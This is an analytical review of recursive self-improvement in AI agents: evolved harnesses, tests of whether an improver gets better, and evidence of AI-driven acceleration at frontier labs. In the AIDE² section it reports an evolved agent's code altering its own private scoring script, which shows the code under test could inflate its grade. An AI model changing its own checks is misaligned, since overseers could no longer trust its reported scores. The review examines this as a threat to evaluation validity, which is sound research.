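The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and included its full search history in its main prompts. The final agent chooses among five broad strategies, such as a conservative edit or an aggressive rewrite, and favours those that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it continues from its best solution with a different strategy, which helps when the current strategy has stalled.

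The final agent's prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history. They also list recent error messages if at least 15% of the agent's solutions have had bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 1/7 the length of the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 1/50 the length on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts use less of the budget per step, so the agent can take more steps. These changes aren't specific to one kind of task, which is consistent with the gains transferring widely.

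One of the additions, meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution with a lucky score, had no effect. It penalised each of the top solutions according to its distance from their median score, which can't change their order. Suppose the median is 80 and the penalty is half the distance. Scores of 90 and 84 become 85 and 82, and the first solution still wins. When the researchers replayed the rule over the held-out runs, they found it had never altered a choice. The rule may have been added along with a useful change, or in a rewrite that got a lucky grade. Replaying stored runs takes little compute and can identify parts of a harness that can be deleted.

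The final agent's code also repairs a fault in one task's private scoring script, which crashed on every test case if any single case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it shows that the code under test could affect its own private score. It may also explain part of the rise in the grade, because versions with the repair kept points that earlier versions lost. This is another reason the external benchmarks are better evidence.

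### When the foundation model changes

Foundation models improve every few months, and a newer one may already have the abilities that a harness was evolved to add to an older one. Esakkiraja and colleagues evolved their harnesses with GPT-5.4 and then ran them unchanged with GPT-5.5. The last column of this table shows how much of the gap between the original score and 100% each harness closed.

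| Benchmark | GPT-5.4, original to evolved | GPT-5.5, original to evolved | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | 40.0% to 75.0% | 50.8% to 78.7% | 58%, then 57% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 23.3% to 43.7% | 37.8% to 48.5% | 27%, then 17% |
| AutomationBench | 57.1% to 83.2% | 59.6% to 84.9% | 61%, then 63% |

The evolved harness added fewer points with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks. The gain fell from 35.0 to 27.9 on the first, from 20.4 to 10.7 on the second and from 26.1 to 25.3 on the third. On the first and third, this was mostly because GPT-5.5 had less room for improvement. On the second, EnterpriseOps-Gym, the harness helped less even allowing for that, but GPT-5.5 also ran at a higher reasoning setting there. GPT-5.4 with the evolved harness still beat GPT-5.5 with the original one on every benchmark. All of these scores include the tasks used to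 evolve the harness.

AIDE²'s gains also carried over to stronger models, though unevenly. With a budget of $20 per run, the final harness beat the starting one on ALE-Bench with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final harness, above Fable 5's 1796 with the starting one. The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller, and Fable 5's was within one standard error. Some of the ALE-Bench gain came from avoiding failed runs, since 48 runs with the starting harness ended early when prompts exceeded the model's context window.

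A harness can also produce a larger gain with a different model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench harness did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues evolved the Mendel Gödel Machine's harness with a Qwen model, whose SWE-bench score rose by 10.0 points. On the same 60 tasks, the harness raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 16.7 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 30.0. Both DeepSeek models started well below the Qwen model, so they had more room to improve. Weng and colleagues found that their evolved harness helped every GPT and Claude model they tried, which they attribute to changes in its workflow and tools. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness evolved with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested, by 4 to 23 points.

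Other harnesses have lowered the scores of models they weren't built for. When Zheng and colleagues swapped harnesses between models, the one evolved with GPT-5.4 raised that model's score by 5.5 points but lowered GLM's by 7.3. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) reports a larger loss on software-security tasks, where a harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 12.2 points. The same harness raised Gemma-4-31B's score by 24.5 points, while a harness built for Gemma raised it by 32.2.

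Such differences probably arise because a harness often corrects one model's particular weaknesses. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), for example, an evolved harness helped a 4-billion-parameter model deliver a finished plan in 88% of attempts, up from 59%. On tasks that the model could finish with or without the harness, the plans hardly improved. A 9-billion-parameter model already delivered a plan 97% of the time, so the same correction would have helped it very little.

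An evolved harness may save little work if a new model can evolve its own. In *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026), a harness evolved with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for financial tasks raised GPT-4o mini's score by 3.95 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 5.37. Another 20 rounds of optimization with each new model added 7.28 and 2.47 points. But when the 20 rounds started from the original harness, the final scores were only 1.19 and 0.68 points lower. In this case the new models could quickly recover most of the gain from the earlier search. All three models are small and fairly old, and a harness from a longer search might be harder to replace. To check this for a new model, a builder can run two short searches with the same budget, one from the original harness and one from the evolved harness.

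## Testing whether the system has become better at improving itself

A harness that works on new tasks and with new models has made the agent better at its job, but it may not have made the system better at improving itself. Task scores can't show whether it has, because the agent and its improver (whatever proposes and writes the changes) usually change together.

Suppose a bug-repairing agent solves 40% of held-out bugs. One round of self-improvement takes it to 50%, and a second round at the same cost takes it to 57%. The gain has fallen from 10 points to 7, so the improver seems to have got worse. But the second round started from a better agent, which had fewer easy improvements left. Running both improvers on both agents would separate the two effects:

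| Starting agent | Gain with the old improver | Gain with the new improver |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent, at 40% | 10 points | 14 points |
| New agent, at 50% | 5 points | 7 points |

The original run shows only the 10 and the 7. The other two numbers show that the new improver improves either agent 40% more than the old one does, and that further improvement has become twice as hard.

The opposite mistake, crediting the improver for a change in the agent, is just as easy to make. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe two agents that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to the first agent's score and 0.8 to the second's, so a system that moved from the first to the second would appear to have an improver eight times as good, even if the improver hadn't changed. They also prove that repeating the run doesn't help if each agent always comes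 with the same improver. To separate the two effects, evaluators have to test an improver on an agent it did not originally work on.

### The experiment

The direct test is to give the old and new improvers identical copies of one agent and the same budget, then compare the resulting agents on held-out tasks. Starting the improvers from two different agents with equal scores is not enough, as the example of 0.1 and 0.8 shows.

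The budget has to cover every resource that an improver could use more of. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which describes a system that can revise its own improvement procedures, sets separate limits on tokens, time, compute and calls to the evaluator. It also scores the version that the improver releases, not the best one it produced. This is sensible because keeping a good version is part of the improver's job.

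Developing the new improver also takes resources, which *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) counts as part of the improvement budget. Suppose the new improver adds 14 points per run instead of 10, but developing it took the same resources as five runs. If all the agents are equally easy to improve, it must work on at least 13 of them for its total gain to exceed what the old improver would have achieved with the same resources.

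Few researchers run this test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed that their improver had got better, 23 reported a related comparison, but only four gave both improvers the same starting material and budget. Seven compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation did. That comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It doesn't isolate the improver's ability, because after the first few edits the improvers in the two runs are working on different agents.

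### When gains accelerate

A better improver is necessary for self-improvement to speed up by itself, but it isn't sufficient. Let d be the gain in the first round, and suppose each later round costs the same and gains r times as much as the one before. After n rounds,

total gain = d × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

If r is below 1, the total never exceeds d/(1 − r). In the bug-repairing example r is 0.7, so the limit is about 3.3 times the first gain, and the agent would approach 73% but never pass it. If r stays above 1, each round adds more than the last and the total grows without bound.

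| Ratio r | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | None |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 | None |

The totals are in multiples of the first gain. If the ratio of each gain to the previous one isn't constant, gains can shrink in every round and still add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. A few measured ratios therefore aren't enough to tell what happens in the long run.

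The ratio combines the two effects in the earlier table:

r = m × h

Here m is the new improver's gain divided by the old improver's gain when both start from the same agent, and h is the old improver's gain from the new agent divided by its gain from the old agent. In the example, m is 1.4 and h is 0.5, so r, their product, is 0.7. The improver became better, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty. It would have had to become twice as good to keep the gains steady. Testing both improvers on one agent measures only m, so supporting a claim of acceleration also requires testing the old improver on the new agent.

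A success rate can't go above 100%, so gains measured in percentage points must eventually shrink, even if the system is getting better at improving itself. Acceleration is easier to see in a contest rating or in the resources needed to reach a fixed standard.

### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that solves coding tasks also edits its own code, so getting better at one could plausibly help with the other. Getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent edit its code in this way. The system's procedure for turning a failed task into a request for an improvement never changes.

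Hyperagents removes both restrictions by putting two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work. The meta agent edits the whole program, including its own code, after reading the results of earlier versions. The archive works as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave each method five runs of 100 iterations to get better at two jobs at once, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. These are the median scores on held-out tests:

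| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Guessing should get roughly half of the paper review decisions right, but the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Most runs with a fixed meta agent also scored zero. So perhaps 0.5 of the full system's 0.710 comes from learning to give a valid answer, and only the remaining 0.2 from judging papers well.

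The full system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either job. On coding, where the Darwin Gödel Machine needs no adapting, the editable meta agent gave no visible advantage. Hyperagents scored 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 30.7%, though Hyperagents also started from a lower score.

### The transfer to mathematics grading

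To test the meta agent separately, Zhang and colleagues define a measure called imp@k. They freeze a meta agent and let it produce up to k new task agents, starting from a given task agent A. The validation score picks the best of these, and

imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of A.

Zhang and colleagues used a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and compared the grades with those of human experts. From each earlier run on papers and robots, they took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot. They transferred either the whole hyperagent or one of its two parts to the new job and allowed 50 iterations. Each row of the table has five runs. They calculated 95% intervals by resampling these runs. With five runs, each interval extends from the lowest result to the highest.

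| What they transferred | Median imp@50 | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Meta agent and task agent | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |

The second and fourth rows together are the experiment described above, because the old and new meta agents started from the same task agent. Every run with the new meta agent beat every run with the old one. If the two were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 252 times. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count Hyperagents as a proper test because the transfer they examined moved the task agent and meta agent together. A version dated November 2026 transfers them separately, which resolves that objection. The runs used the same number of iterations but not necessarily the same number of tokens, since an evolved meta agent may use more per iteration.

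It is much less clear what the new meta agents were better at. The starting task agent again scored zero because its output was in the wrong format, so part of the 0.620 came from learning the right format. The transferred meta agents had already encountered this problem in paper review, and they brought tools for tracking scores and a memory of what had worked. They may have learned something general about improving programs, or mostly how to fix this kind of formatting problem. The old meta agent also fixed it at least once, in a run with the transferred task agent that reached 0.560.

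A longer comparison suggests that the advantage was mainly early. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 200 iterations with meta agents that could keep rewriting themselves. It reached a median of 0.640 when it started from transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from the original one, but the difference was not significant. The transferred hyperagents had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations with their meta agents frozen, so these results show no sign that their gains were compounding. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

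A cleaner test would start from a grader that already gives valid answers, such as the human-designed ProofAutoGrader. A transferred meta agent improved ProofAutoGrader's accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search. Running the original meta agent from the same grader for the same 200 iterations would show how much of that four-point gain came from what the transferred agent had learned.

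### AIDE²'s ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes an "ignition test" of whether an agent that AIDE² had discovered could take over rewriting the system. In one arm, the agent from step 47 did the rewriting. In the other, Weco's human-built agent did it, as in the main run. The goal in both arms was to improve the same step-47 agent, and each arm had three runs of 50 steps.

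The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent doing the rewriting and 0.782 with the human-built one. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, which could mean that it made improvements faster. The researchers call the test inconclusive because three runs per arm are too few to tell. They also compared only the grades the loop used for selection and did not test the final agents on outside benchmarks.

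The tasks may have left little room for improvement. The human-built agent had also improved the step-47 agent to 0.778 in the main run, so all of these efforts ended close to 0.78. If that is near the highest achievable score on these tasks, even a much better improver would end with about the same score. Starting from an earlier agent would leave more room, but the step-47 agent would then have to be prevented from reading its own code, because it could otherwise copy its existing improvements into the earlier agent.

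A tie is also consistent with recursive gain, because the human-built agent was a strong baseline and the step-47 agent descends from a much simpler one. Having that simpler agent do the rewriting would show how much the lineage had improved at this task.

### Other tests from 2026

Some smaller experiments had clearer results. In a test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng single out, MetaRSI's updated improver added 7.2 points to a system, and its original improver added 4.9 to an identical copy, so m was about 1.5. The gains would accelerate only if the original improver could still get more than 68% of its earlier gain from the improved system.

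*Sivia* (Yuan, Gao et al., 2026) tested a system that draws overview figures for scientific papers. The system has one set of instructions for drawing and another, the updater, for revising the drawing instructions. The original updater and a version revised over two rounds each edited the same drawing instructions in response to the same human comments. On 48 new papers, the instructions edited by the revised updater produced figures that showed 9.9 percentage points more of the required relationships correctly. However, people had decided which changes to keep while the updater was being revised. The comments also came from the run in which the updater was revised, so the revised updater may have handled them better than it would handle new ones.

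The result can depend on the model that does the improving, since STOP's gains with GPT-4 did not appear with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) compared an evolving improver with a fixed one. Its agents rewrite themselves using only records of earlier rewrites, with no task scores during the search. After ten generations, the evolving version's success rate on a set of SWE-bench tasks was 1.7 percentage points higher than the fixed version's with GPT models and 2.9 points higher with DeepSeek models. These differences are four and seven extra successes in 240 attempts, and with one search per condition, they could easily be due to chance.

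*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures something narrower, an agent's ability to improve a training algorithm. It gives agents ten research codebases and four hours on one GPU for each. It then runs the edited code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model with a hidden evaluator. A score of 0.1 matches the original algorithm's result, and 1.0 is perfect.

The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 of them scored below 0.1. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores understate the systems' performance, because a perfect score is out of reach on many of the tasks. For example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters won't solve every problem in a hard coding benchmark, however well someone trains it.

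Of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only settings such as training length and learning rate. These averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by replacing the quantity it optimizes, and averaged 0.226. Some of the difference arises because the stronger systems made this second kind of change more often.

Designing a better training algorithm could be one step in a recursive loop, but no agent in this benchmark trains its own successor, and the benchmark has no second round. *RecurSciBench* (2026) describes several other new benchmarks, which test whether agents reuse skills or apply experience to new tasks. These also measure abilities that recursive gain would need, rather than recursive gain itself.

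### How many runs would settle it

The number of runs needed depends on how much the final scores vary when someone repeats the whole search. If their standard deviation is σ and the true difference between two improvers is δ, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% level, with

runs per improver ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

plus one or two when the number is small. For illustration, suppose that the final grades in AIDE²'s test have a standard deviation of 0.01.

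| Difference in final grade | Runs per improver |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 17 |
| 0.002, as observed | About 400 |

With that much variation, three runs per arm could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.03, which is 40% of the main run's total gain. Seventeen runs per arm would be a sensible target, since they could detect a difference of 0.01, roughly the gain from one accepted rewrite. At the main run's pace, those 34 runs of 50 steps would take about 140 days in total, though they could run in parallel. For Hyperagents' long comparison, the spread of the five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.07. Confirming a difference of 0.03 there would take around 95 runs per arm, but ten would be enough for a difference of 0.10.

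A smaller experiment is to have each improver write many separate edits to the same agent and count how many pass a careful test. Detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 7% to 14% takes about 300 edits from each improver, the same number as in six 50-step runs. This experiment doesn't measure skill at planning a long series of edits, so it works best as a first check.

Showing that gains are accelerating takes more evidence. Suppose gains vary by 30% from run to run, and the true average gain in each round is 1.2 times that of the round before. Distinguishing this from steady gains takes about 43 runs of each of two consecutive rounds. Even if the average gain grew between those rounds, it may not grow again in the next.

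## Judging progress where AI helps a laboratory build its next model

Researchers can reset a self-editing agent to an earlier version and rerun the search with a different improver, but they can't do this with a company. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use their current models to help build the next ones. This work also involves repeatedly proposing changes, testing them and keeping some, but people choose the goals and approve the important changes. The changes reach the model's weights, through training runs that cost too much to repeat just for a comparison. Computing power also grows from one model to the next, and outsiders see little of the data.

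This makes it hard to tell how much of a gain came from AI. A new model may be better because the company bought more chips, because its researchers had a good idea, or because the previous model helped them test more ideas. AI's contribution is the difference between the model the company built and the one it would have built without AI, but nobody can observe the second model. A few contributions are easy to trace, such as the code from AlphaEvolve that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But when a researcher has an idea while reading the results of an experiment that Claude designed, ran and summarised, there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

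Some of the available measurements track participation, which is how much of the research AI does. Others track output, such as the amount of code, or speed, which is how fast the models improve. None directly measures recursive gain. Doing so would require giving an older and a newer model the same research programme and resources.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The estimate is part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers agent oversight and the use of computing power.

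IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

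This measures participation, and it depends on a Claude model's judgement of Claude's work. The steep rise may also exaggerate the change. If Claude was already collaborating on most tasks, a modest improvement could have led it to take the lead on many of them at about the same time. A large share also does not imply a large speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast.

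Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's total output. This estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

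Workers' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI don't establish how much it helps a laboratory. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers for value, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. When METR (2026) timed open-source developers on real tasks in late 2025, those who had also taken part in its earlier study took about 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The true effect could be larger, because some developers and tasks that would have benefited most never entered the experiment.

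### Twice the speed at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

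The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate depends a good deal on which models are included and what trend shape the analyst fits. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's chart and found that the data also matched well with a sudden jump at Claude Mythos, a larger kind of model, followed by a moderately steeper trend.

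| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times after the jump |

A steeper trend doesn't show what caused it. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But METR also thought that other factors helped start the faster trend in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's finding, from interviews with the people involved, that the advances behind Mythos Preview came without significant help from AI. So on METR's account, the main cause of the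 acceleration changed after it began. That is possible, since a better model has to exist before it can help with research, but showing that it happened takes evidence beyond the trend itself.

The public can't examine that evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers move faster. Its public and private accounts had already differed on the size of the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible.

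A change in training methods may also be enough to nearly double the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Such an acceleration may show up on only some tests. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an index built from a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration.

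### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI has published a measurement that doesn't rely on benchmark tasks. Before a language model learns to follow instructions, it learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N pieces of text that actually came next. Perplexity, the more familiar measure, is the exponential of this average. Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use it to compare models and to agree on safety standards.

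In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss now falls about as much in seven months as it did in four years before.

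This measures speed in one part of training, and there is a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and, once it fixed the problem, could apply two years of human research and unused computing power all at once. If that is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a decline driven by AI research is more likely to stay fast. Another year or two of models would help tell the explanations apart.

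Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a break in OpenAI's loss that does not appear in two broad capability indices. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

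### A steady index at Google

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

Late the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already controlled part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. The two statements may not conflict, since the second could refer to later work or to any help from AI at all. Progress can also hold steady because AI is helping, if it would otherwise have slowed. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index,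 and we can't tell from Kavukcuoglu's remark how fast Gemini would have improved without AI.

### Choosing which experiments to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to testing a model's own ability as a researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each model designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent implements the experiments for every model on one GPU, with 40 hours of GPU time per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

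The compute multiplier measures how much computing time a model saves. If an expert's final result took 40 hours and the model matches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But the quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

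The two trends can differ because progress on a problem usually slows towards the end. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the rest. A model whose score is about 5% higher than the expert's throughout will match the expert's final score in half the time. Its multiplier is 2, but its final result is only about 5% better.

*TasteVal* measures efficiency at one part of research, under favourable conditions. When the models worked on variations of four of the problems without a scoring function, their multipliers fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions. Some combined or modified known methods, but none contained an invented component. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so the problems may not have called for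 invention. The strongest human runs were clearly better in one respect. In those runs, the experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, a habit that will lead a system to accept changes that scored well only by luck.

The benchmark doesn't test whether a model's help makes its successor a better researcher. The newer models could have improved because of human research or more computing power.

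### Will progress keep accelerating?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI progress is self-reinforcing. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and saw only the public version. Cotra starts from the estimate that AI has doubled the speed of progress and infers how much it must be speeding up researchers.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, and AI research mainly speeds up the second. If the two used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods contributed two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally,

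speed of improvement in methods ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments)

so with the same computing power, a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much research work. Allowing for the fact that the easiest ideas go first, Cotra arrives at about ten. As models improve, researchers should speed up further, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar view and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

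The tenfold figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If research work counted for a third instead of half, the same speed-up would take 8 to 27 times as much research work. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold gain, which is consistent with the tenfold figure, but self-reports of this kind have been unreliable. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it isn't evidence that AI did.

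Those who expect a slowdown can point to other fields. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the research effort kept growing. Bloom's team found the same pattern in farming and medicine.

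A single large boost from AI would therefore wear off. Suppose each new improvement takes 20% more work than the last. A laboratory that suddenly works ten times as fast will be back to its old pace after about 13 improvements, because 1.2¹³ is slightly more than 10. To keep speeding up, the laboratory needs a boost that grows faster than the difficulty. Cotra accepts this and expects the boost to grow that quickly, since each better model should help more than the last. The disagreement is mostly about how large that effect is, and a year of data from one company is too little to measure it.

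Experiments could also limit progress, because a faster researcher still has to wait for training runs to finish. *TasteVal* is relevant here because a model that needs half as many GPU hours has in effect doubled the supply. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that choosing experiments better would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that results from one GPU carry over to the largest training runs, and that models can keep improving without inventing anything.

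### Does it count as self-improvement?

Some researchers think the label is misleading. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, notes that some observers see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that for years people have used each generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks attempts to have models improve AI systems on their own have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into the next model, and others only to a process that runs without people.

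Whether this process is self-modification depends on what counts as the system. Claude does not decide what its successor will be. The company, including Claude and the researchers, does change itself, but so does any company that buys better tools. It is more useful to know whether each new model contributes more to its successor than the previous model contributed to it.

A company could test this on a small scale by giving a newly finished model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, and having the other half keep the old one for two months. All the teams would have the same computing budget and would try to improve the same small model. The company would then score each team's version on held-out tests. The result would not cover the largest training runs, but any difference beyond chance would be due to the newer model and not to more chips or to researchers having better ideas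 that year.
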